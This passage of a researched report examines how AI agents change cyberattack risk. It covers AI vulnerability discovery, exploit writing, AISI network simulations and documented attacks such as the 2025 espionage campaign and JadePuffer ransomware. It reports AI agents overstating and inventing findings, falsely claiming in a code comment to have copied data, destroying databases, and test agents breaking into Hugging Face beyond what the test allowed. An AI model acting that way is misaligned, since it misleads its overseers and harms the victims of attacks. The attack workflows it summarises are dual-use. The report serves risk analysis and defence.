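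The share of these users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The study has no baseline for how many techniques the same people would have managed with Metasploit and a search engine, and it does not show how often their attacks succeeded. Most of the users used the model to prepare an attack, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

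Expertise still matters. According to Anthropic, the most lasting difference between the highest-risk attackers and the rest is the software they build around the model to link the stages of an attack with little human input. Designing that software takes skill. Schneier concedes that all these systems work better for skilled attackers. The same may hold in biology, where 80,000 Hours expects language models to assist novices and specialised design tools to help sophisticated groups. AI can reduce the skill an attack requires and still help experts a great deal, so a study that measures only novices will miss part of the added risk.

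### A change in kind or in degree

Happe and colleagues believe that agents are a new kind of offensive tool. Earlier tools could be unpredictable, open-ended in their impact or available to almost anyone, but a tool with one of these properties was limited in the other two respects. With agents, all three change at once, so limits in one respect no longer offset the others. Zhuo and colleagues also describe a "qualitative shift", because attackers once had to choose between striking many victims and tailoring an attack to one, and agents let them tailor attacks to many.

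Koch argues that agents change misuse risk in degree, by making familiar attacks cheaper and faster. Koch does not expect every small criminal to become an elite hacker, but expects many to buy services that adapt public exploits for them or guide them once they are inside a network. Schneier, Adkins and Evron similarly argue that an agent need not surpass people at everything, because excelling in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough. An attack can become faster or more widespread without being new. One reader of the version on Schneier's blog, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), objected that the essay's emphasis on skill was misplaced and that the real problem was scale.

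Most of the evidence so far favours a change in degree. Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and found that attackers used language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly warn that AI is transforming cyber risk within months. Yet they recommend faster patching, fewer exposed systems and stronger login checks, which they say "are not new, but are now urgent". Schneier remarks that security professionals have been giving the same advice for years, if not decades. The agencies evidently do not think that AI agents have made the standard defences useless, although old advice can still be the best answer to a new kind of threat.

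Cheaper attacks and a lower skill requirement are enough to raise misuse risk, even without new kinds of attack. In the worked example, successes go from 10 to 120 because more people make more attempts, all using known methods and each with the same 1% chance of success.

Even if all three factors change at once, a defence could still offset the changes. Because the factors multiply, a defence that cuts the chance of success tenfold cuts expected harm tenfold, however many people and attempts there are. To show that the old checks no longer work, Happe and colleagues must also show that agents weaken the checks themselves. This is plausible for some checks, since agents have no equivalent of Metasploit's catalogue for defenders to work through. But the limit on PIN attempts is as strict for an agent as for a thief.

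The stronger claim, that agents also find attacks that are not on any list, matters more for forecasting. Blaze and colleagues could recommend a key length for the next 20 years because they assumed that attackers would only search faster, and they could estimate how much faster. If agents only make known attacks cheaper, defenders can make a similar but rougher forecast by starting from today's rate of break-ins and estimating how far costs will fall. They can then prepare for more attacks of the same kind. If agents also find unlisted attacks, defenders cannot base their estimate on past attacks. They would need to know how many flaws agents can find in software that older tools have already searched.

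## Whether AI finds software flaws that automated testing misses

A good way to see what AI agents add is to test them on software that older tools have already searched. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs fuzzers continually on about 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, according to a figure quoted on the ASW software security podcast. AI agents have still found many new flaws in these projects, including some that had survived more than a decade of fuzzing. This suggests that agents are more than a faster version of the tools defenders already have.

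### Why fuzzers miss flaws that a reader can see

Fuzzers miss logic flaws that don't cause a crash, but a programmer may see them in the code. Suppose a theatre's booking site checks the price when a customer first picks a seat, but not when they change seats. Anyone who buys a £15 balcony seat can then switch to a £90 seat in the stalls without paying more. The site never crashes, but a programmer can notice that the code for changing seats has no price check.

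Developers can help a fuzzer catch such flaws by adding detectors, which report when a program does something it never should, such as opening a private file. But the fuzzer still has to generate an input that triggers the flaw. A program that unpacks compressed archives immediately rejects nearly all random data, so random inputs rarely reach flaws deeper in its code. The JPEG-making fuzzer could not get past the 14-character phrase for a similar reason.

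Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* shows how little extra computing power helps with such flaws. The team had won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and wanted a controlled test of its methods. It gathered 54 known flaws in 22 open-source Java projects. Of these, 19 were real published vulnerabilities, 20 came from the contest, and the team inserted the other 15, copying real patterns. It then ran Jazzer, a leading Java fuzzer that has detectors of the kind described above.

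With three processor cores and 12 hours per target, Jazzer triggered 8 of the 54 flaws. With 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, it triggered no more, whereas a brute-force key search would have tried about 33 times as many keys. In 46% of cases Jazzer never reached the vulnerable code, and in another 39% it reached the code but could not produce an input that triggered the flaw. On half the targets, it took at most 15 minutes to reach 95% of the code it would ever reach.

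The team then tried its own system, Gondar, which runs Jazzer alongside language-model agents. The agents read the code and write inputs meant to reach and trigger a flaw, and Jazzer rapidly varies those inputs, including the ones that fail. The best version of Gondar triggered 41 of the 54 flaws. Seven flaws were triggered only when the agents and Jazzer worked together. In one of these cases, the agent identified the kind of file needed but made a small error in writing it, which Jazzer's random changes corrected.

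The team that designed Gondar also designed the test, and more than a third of the flaws came from the contest Gondar was built to win, so its margin over Jazzer may be smaller on other software. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of some of the published flaws, but that cannot explain the three zero-days Gondar found during the contest or another it found later in a widely used Java database.

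### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. The company released the model only to selected organisations. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

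*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company ran the search. Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access and was given a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. After the first request, it almost always worked without human help. Carlini and colleagues preferred to test the model on zero-days rather than known flaws because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. When they gave Mythos Preview some known flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to published accounts of how to exploit them.

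One of the zero-days was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses to read and write video files. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz this type of software. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Every fuzzer and human reviewer then missed it for 16 years. It causes a problem only if a count inside a single video frame goes far higher than it would in a normal video. Random changes to ordinary videos are very unlikely to push the count that high, but someone reading the code can see that two parts of the program are written for different maximum counts.

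Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It is therefore good evidence that reading code finds flaws that fuzzing misses, but not that fuzzing had missed a very dangerous one. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was more serious. It would have let an attacker remotely crash machines again and again.

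The company also runs its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale. With one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third grade and none above it. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program, the fifth grade, on ten fully updated targets. That is a low success rate, but an attacker may need only one success. Mythos Preview also caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6.

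Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are errors in how programs handle memory, which fuzzers also look for. The researchers concentrated on these errors partly because an existing tool can automatically confirm that they are real. All 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 reported in the Firefox browser were real. These results mainly show that AI can search better for a familiar type of flaw. The company's list of findings includes a logic flaw in Linux, but the evidence on logic flaws is much more limited.

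Some evidence that AI finds flaws automated testing misses comes from an AI agent that the security researchers Joseph Thacker and JD spent five months building to look for flaws in websites. PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers, reports that much of the serious harm the agent uncovered came from broken access control, as when a site lets one customer open another's records. These flaws don't cause crashes, so nothing confirms a finding automatically. About 80% of the agent's raw findings were false, and adding a second agent to try to disprove them only lowered that to about 60%. Other people had already reported 35 of the 126 flaws the pair submitted, which suggests that other people, or their tools, could find a good share of them anyway.

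### From a flaw to an exploit

Mythos Preview's largest improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was in writing exploits, which people have to do themselves when they use fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues gave both models a set of Firefox vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's protections, including the barrier that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone could not have taken over a real user's machine.

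In two other cases, the model started from Linux flaws that an automated fuzzer had discovered and developers had fixed. It turned each into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say this work has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Old fuzzer crash reports may therefore be more useful to attackers than they used to be, if the attackers can find machines without the fix.

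Some of the company's engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. They were professional engineers, so their success is weak evidence of what complete novices could do.

### How AI-found flaws differ

Statistics on published vulnerabilities give a wider view than tests by a single company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they discover. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that flaws found with AI are more likely to allow remote code execution. This lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance, which is among the worst things a flaw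 can allow.

The severity of AI-found flaws could mean that AI is especially good at finding serious flaws, or that people direct it towards code where serious flaws are common. Carlini and colleagues, for example, had the model rank every file by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, with code that handles data from the internet near the top, and started with the highest-ranked files. They also sent the most severe findings for human review first. If other teams work the same way, AI-found flaws would look more dangerous than average even if AI were no better at finding dangerous ones. Comparing AI and fuzzers on the same programs, as Team Atlanta did, avoids this problem.

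### Simulated attacks on whole networks

To break into an organisation, an attacker usually has to combine several weaknesses. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulation, The Last Ones, to test this ability. The attacker starts with some access to a simulated company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the simulation didn't properly test its skill on the machinery.

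AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in ten, the same as the older version. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the two versions explain some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals, because people who thought GPT-5.5 was about as good had often looked at results for the older one. Many of the tests they used were also so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

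The Last Ones is weak evidence that AI finds new routes, because its designers planted a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted route.

| Model | Network | Planted route | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, older version | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
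| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models were given only the objective. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. This is the clearest case so far of open-ended problem solving in a cyberattack, because even the network's builders could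 not have written down the solution beforehand.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind another barrier. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold than of their ability to break in from outside. But real networks contain configuration mistakes too, and AISI thinks that more computing power or a human guide could improve the models' results.

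Tests on real products also suggest a sharp improvement during 2026. The security company Irregular gives models a goal, such as getting past the protections of a product currently on sale, without planting a flaw for them to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easiest of these challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, human experts checked the model's findings but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in a web browser and first combined them into a successful attack after 29 hours. Investigators later found that the copy of the browser lacked some protections that ordinary users have.

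### The phpIPAM test

A much smaller test complicates the picture. The researcher Eddie Zhang had a vulnerability in phpIPAM, a web program for keeping track of network addresses, that nobody had yet published. No model could have read about it. PentesterLab's account of July 2026 describes what happened when Zhang tried several AI-assisted methods on it:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Semgrep, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns | Missed the flaw |
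| Strix, an autonomous agent, given almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens | Missed the flaw |
| Leading commercial models | Found it on some attempts |
| A model on a local computer, reading every file in turn | Found it every time |

Almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file, so the local model was not necessarily more capable than the others. The autonomous agent failed because it had to decide where to look and presumably looked in the wrong places. The file-by-file review required no such decisions, but it used 120 million tokens, twice as many as the agent. Zhang could afford this because running a model on a local computer costs little more than the electricity.

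This counts against the idea that AI finds flaws mainly by planning long, ingenious investigations. The review was close to brute force, but it went through a list of files rather than possible inputs or known flaws, and it still required understanding each file well enough to see what was wrong with it. Semgrep can go through the same files far more quickly, yet it missed the flaw. So the test does not refute the claim that AI finds things older tools miss, though it suggests that much of AI's success comes from thorough coverage.

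The search with Mythos Preview also relied on coverage. Carlini and colleagues assigned each agent a different file so that hundreds of agents would not all find the same flaw, and they did about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD. The agents had more freedom than Zhang's local model because they could run the program and experiment with it, but the researchers had already made sure that an agent would examine each promising file.

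One flaw in one program cannot show which method is generally better. Reading files one at a time should work best when a mistake is visible within one file. In the theatre example, the price check might be in one file and the seat-changing code in another, and each could look reasonable on its own. An agent that can follow a suspicion from file to file has a better chance of noticing the problem. Still, the method was useful beyond the flaw that Zhang already knew about, as the same set-up later found a previously unknown vulnerability in another program, myVesta, within eight hours.

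An agent can also choose to fuzz a program instead of reading its code. PentesterLab describes a trial of GPT-5.5-Cyber on zlib, a data-compression library that experts have reviewed many times. The model predicted that another review would probably find nothing, so it built a fuzzing set-up covering around a dozen parts of the library. When one test caused a crash, the model determined that the crash depended on conditions unlikely to occur in real use. The work took about a day, whereas PentesterLab would expect it to take specialists weeks. If agents can do this routinely, many programs that nobody has had time to fuzz will get their first thorough search, and either a defender or an attacker could run it.

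### Flaws found per dollar

People disagree about whether agents or fuzzers find more flaws per dollar, partly because they have no agreed way of counting. A fuzzer takes work to set up but can then run cheaply for years. An agent needs only a sentence or two of instructions, but every file it searches costs money. The ASW podcast put the price in April 2026 at about $10 per file for each run, with three or four runs needed to be sure of a finding. Searching a 500-file program would therefore cost $15,000 to $20,000. The podcast's writer had leaned towards thinking that fuzzing found more flaws for the same amount of computing, but dropped this view largely because the industry had already embraced agents, rather than because anyone had measured the difference.

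Team Atlanta did measure it, at least for its 54 flaws:

| Method | Total cost | Flaws triggered | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 50 cores for 24 hours per target | $3,264 | 8 | $408 |
| Gondar with a leading commercial model | about $2,400–3,100 | 37–41 | $66–74 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model | $392 | 35 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model | $182 | 27 | $7 |

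The first row makes fuzzing look too expensive, because Jazzer had triggered the same number of flaws with about a thirty-third of the computing. If the price falls in proportion, the smaller run cost around $98, or $12 per flaw, about the same as Gondar with GLM-5. Fuzzing is cheap for the flaws it can reach, but another $3,000 of it triggered no more. A developer with new code should probably fuzz it briefly and then use agents. An attacker who targets heavily fuzzed software has only the flaws that fuzzing missed left to find, so spending on agents is likely to pay off much better than more fuzzing.

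These prices also come from a test in which every target had a known flaw. In a real search, most runs find nothing, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will succeed. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the full set of 1,000 runs cost almost $20,000. The set also produced several dozen other findings, so if there were 40 in all, the average cost would be about $500 each. Checking adds to the cost when no tool can confirm a finding. If 60% of findings are false, there are one and a half false findings for every real one. If an expert charges $100 to check each finding, checking costs $250 per real flaw, far more than the computing in any row of the table except the first.

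Computing costs are falling quickly, which favours exhaustive reading of code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at one of its network simulations at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. At those rates, a review as long as the one that found the phpIPAM flaw would cost about $100 with the Claude models and less than $2 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest on The Last Ones, and GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. But a model could find the phpIPAM flaw without being the best, as long as it recognised the mistake when it read the right file.

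## What attackers have done with AI agents

Evidence of what criminals and spies do with AI agents has to come from real break-ins, and nearly all of it dates from after mid-2025. Laboratory tests measure only what an agent can do when the people running it want it to succeed and, usually, nobody is defending the target.

### Four beginners and a chatbot

In June 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council gave four people a set of online puzzles that teach basic hacking skills. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years' experience. They solved some levels with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and others with Google and other web sources. According to DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, published in 2024, ChatGPT was much faster when a participant needed a specific command. It was less useful for open-ended tasks, and the beginners had trouble telling when it was wrong. On one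 puzzle it gave a 30-character answer with 25 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the mistake was easy to miss. A wrong answer like this misled one participant for more than an hour.

DFRLab's experiment had only four participants, too few to measure uplift, and models have improved so much since then that it is now mainly of historical interest. DFRLab also reviewed other research and found that language models did no better than existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities. It saw no evidence that a model could carry out several stages of an attack without human help. Its forecast, which has held up better than the experiment, was that autonomous systems would help attackers mainly by combining scale with adaptability. It thought that "an army of simple bots" looking for common vulnerabilities might be all that less skilled attackers needed.

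### The espionage campaign of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic identified an attacker who was directing its models to break into organisations. A campaign the company detected that September needed much less human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

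The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and sorting stolen data by its value to the spies. People chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job could in principle oversee 24 jobs at once.

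The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have logins that turned out not to work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group wrote software to connect Claude to its tools, but most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but it is much better evidence that agents save skilled attackers a great deal of labour. It is hard to judge how much harm the group did, since Anthropic does not name the victims or publish technical traces that outsiders could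 check.

### A zero-day for a mass attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular series on how attackers use AI, reported in February that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. The May edition described a zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI, the first it had seen. Several prominent criminals were planning to use the exploit in a mass attack. There is no known harm from this case, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by alerting the maintainers of the affected software.

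The exploit let an intruder with a valid username and password skip the second login check in a popular program for managing computers through a web page. A developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring the check. This flaw caused no crash for a fuzzer to detect, but Google says leading language models are good at noticing contradictions like this. The case fits the test results on flaws that automated testing misses.

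Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had the textbook layout and abundant explanatory notes typical of a language model, as well as an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google nevertheless has high confidence that AI helped with both.

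Google found that attackers, like other users, mainly used language models for research and troubleshooting. A few were trying out agents. One suspected Chinese group used Strix, the agent that missed the phpIPAM flaw in Zhang's test, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

### Thousands of logins in under six hours

In September, Google described a theft of logins from the second quarter of 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker, who was probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud computers, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a team of agents there. The operation compromised thousands of logins belonging to third parties in less than six hours.

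The attacker had prepared the agents' instructions in advance, much as the author of a scripted tool does. But the instructions were in plain language, and the agents handled errors themselves. Many of the hard-coded exploits that Moore reviewed for Metasploit would have failed at those errors.

According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents worked, rather than any new technique. They cautioned that it was not yet fully autonomous hacking. A Chinese espionage group had tried to build an agent that could explore a target's network by itself, but did not succeed.

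### JadePuffer

Ransomware makes a victim's data unreadable so that the attacker can demand money to restore it. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, and named the attacker JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered one server through a known vulnerability and then attacked a second server that held a working database.

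The agent sent more than 600 separate sets of commands. At one point it created an administrator account and could not log in to it. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account and rebuilt it differently, and the next login succeeded. Clark gives several other examples in which the agent's correction suited the error.

The agent encrypted all 1,342 of the server's configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records. It then deleted entire databases. In a comment in its code, the agent claimed that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

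Even the payment details may have been a mistake. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, though it also belongs to a real wallet that somebody regularly empties. Either the attacker controls that wallet or the model repeated an address from its training data. In the second case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger, and the victim would still have been harmed.

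The evidence does not establish Clark's conclusion that anyone who can pay to run an agent now has the skill to run ransomware. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it cannot tell how much a person had prepared. It also does not know where the agent got the administrator's password for the database. If a person supplied it, that person had already done an important part of the work.

### Exploits built from security updates

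By November, Google had found what it believes is the first attack to run from start to finish without human direction. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google calls exploit_agent. It watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it.

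People had still built the system and set it up. It had comments in Russian showing where to enter the access keys for AI services. Most of the apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests somebody had chosen them. Google found victims' data on the same server but did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

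According to Google, attackers may prefer flaws that already have a fix because an update gives them a limited amount of material to study (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A search for zero-days may have to cover a whole program, as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD did.

Other companies have reported attackers using agents. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes break-ins using Cairn, an open-source agent framework. Google saw Cairn used in an attack on the US aerospace sector. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents involving agents, including JadePuffer and a campaign in Taiwan that took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

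In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. This was not a case of misuse, because no human attacker had directed the agents, but it is evidence that agents can get into a real company's systems.

### Adaptation, scale and skill

The real attacks support the premise that agents change their approach when a step fails. JadePuffer's agent and those in the six-hour campaign corrected errors without waiting for a person. This was easier because a failed login or a faulty command gives a clear result almost at once. The espionage group's agents had more trouble judging whether a discovery was important, and people had to check their conclusions.

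There is also good evidence that a few people can run many attacks in parallel. Claude worked on several of the espionage group's targets at the same time and, at peak, made multiple requests a second. It is less clear whether such attacks are profitable, because none of the companies reports what an attack cost or earned. Some attackers avoid paying for AI by running it on other people's accounts. Matthews reports that Google knew of victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and up to $1 million in total in the worst cases.

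These cases give much less support to the premise that agents supply missing skill. The spies were professionals, the criminals with the zero-day were already prominent, and the attacker in the six-hour campaign had broken into a cloud system before setting up the agents. Nobody knows how skilled JadePuffer's operator was. None of the cases involves a known beginner doing what used to take an expert, though investigators may have missed such people, since they often cannot identify an attacker, let alone find out what the attacker could do without AI. Open-source frameworks such as Cairn may spare later attackers the work of building their own, and Google warns that agents could make attacks accessible to criminals with limited expertise.

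### "Known, unfixed issues"

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, disputes the idea that agents have transformed hacking. He says in Matthews's article that attackers are mostly going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale" rather than using groundbreaking methods. His remark carries extra weight because Google issued it alongside its announcement that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

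The cases largely support his view. JadePuffer's agent exploited flaws that had been public for years and a default security key that nobody had changed. Clark found none of its techniques new or sophisticated. Exploit_agent attacked flaws that already had fixes available. Tenable traces its seven incidents to weak passwords and badly configured login systems. Even the zero-day that Google found in May required a valid password.

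If Hultquist is right, organisations can prevent most of these attacks with familiar measures, like installing updates promptly and changing default passwords. Past experience would also remain a good guide to how attackers get in. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, reports that exploiting vulnerabilities has been the most common way in for six years running. It was therefore already the most common well before attackers had useful AI agents.

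Many of the exploits that AI produces do not work. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and probably came from AI. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes a similar problem at VulnCheck, a company that reviews exploits published online. By mid-August its staff had reviewed 87% as many exploits and write-ups as in all of 2025, a pace that would make the full-year total about 40% higher. Yet their most common reason for rejecting a collection of files was that it contained no exploit code. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks AI makes possible.

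Agents can also be easy to spot. Google found that they often left traces security teams could recognise, and Riley reports that agents running without restrictions were especially noisy. JadePuffer's agent filled its code with comments explaining what it was doing and why. Clark suggests defenders could use such comments to detect these attacks. Google expects agents to become harder to detect as they improve.

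### Why speed matters without novelty

A known flaw remains dangerous until the owner installs the fix. Suppose a company installs each update 14 days after its release. It is safe if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, but exposed for 13 days if they need only one. Faster exploit writing therefore increases the risk even when the flaws are no worse and the exploits are not original.

Within a day of the 2026 disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, attackers launched a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that the company tracking the campaign believes the attackers also used language models to build their exploits. In one organisation, they took control of the network within minutes of getting in. Faster updates would not have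 helped everyone, because other attackers were already using the flaws before the disclosure.

Hultquist warned SiliconANGLE that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". A security team that notices an intruder within an hour may be fast enough to stop a human attacker but too slow to stop an agent that needs only minutes.

Agents can also make old flaws more dangerous, because they can adapt to the quirks that used to protect some neglected servers from scripts. Clark argues that agents can try every published vulnerability with almost no effort, so systems that nobody has updated are more exposed than before.

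AI-written exploits can be dangerous even when most of them fail. If 300 exploits appear and 95% fail, 15 still work, and an attacker can use agents to test them all with little effort. The failed attempts may set off alarms, but this helps only organisations that monitor their alarms. The small firms that agents make worth attacking are among the least likely to do so.

Hultquist's description may also become less accurate. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers were using in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August may have been unusual, and the figures do not show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI. But if the rise continues, fixing known flaws will prevent a smaller share of attacks.

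### What threat reports leave out

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell defences and so have a reason to stress how new and serious the threat is. Anthropic, Sysdig and Google each announced a first of some kind within about a year. On the day Google published its November findings, it released *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own AI security product. Tenable points readers to a product that identifies the weaknesses it describes, and Anthropic argues that Claude's hacking abilities make it crucial for defence. The findings may still be true, and Anthropic was disclosing the misuse of its own product.

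The claims to be first also depend on definitions. In July, Sysdig described JadePuffer as automated from end to end, but in September Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target.

Each company sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic can observe the use of Claude but not of rival models. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, or on a victim's, avoid monitoring by AI companies, and Google suspects one Chinese group of doing so. Statistics on how intruders get in also vary with each company's customers. Mandiant finds that exploiting vulnerabilities is the most common method, but in Rapid7's cases intruders were nearly twice as likely to start with a valid account as with a vulnerability.

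Investigators are also more likely to catch careless attackers. Google learned of exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and it recognised the criminals' zero-day exploit as AI-written partly because nobody had removed the explanatory notes. An attacker who secured the server and removed the notes might have gone unnoticed. Published cases may therefore understate how skilled agents are and how often attackers use AI.

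Above all, none of the companies had a baseline, because they could not watch the same attackers work without AI. DFRLab could do this with its volunteers, but there were only four. The person who stole thousands of logins in under six hours might have needed a day or a month with older tools.

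## Biological weapons: what AI adds on paper and in the laboratory

A language model can propose ten biological experiments in a minute, but each one still needs a laboratory and somebody who can carry it out. An attacker therefore cannot produce a weapon just by leaving an AI agent running overnight, though AI might provide the skill needed to carry out the experiments.

Some researchers measure this uplift by asking people to answer questions or write plans, while others put people in a laboratory with harmless materials and see what they can make. The results differ greatly. In two studies from February 2026 using 2025 models, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on problems they could solve at a computer, but made no significant difference to how many completed a set of laboratory tasks.

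### 40,000 toxic molecules

The best-known early warning came from chemistry. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoids molecules that are likely to be poisonous, but the researchers had it look for them instead to see what would happen. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than those.

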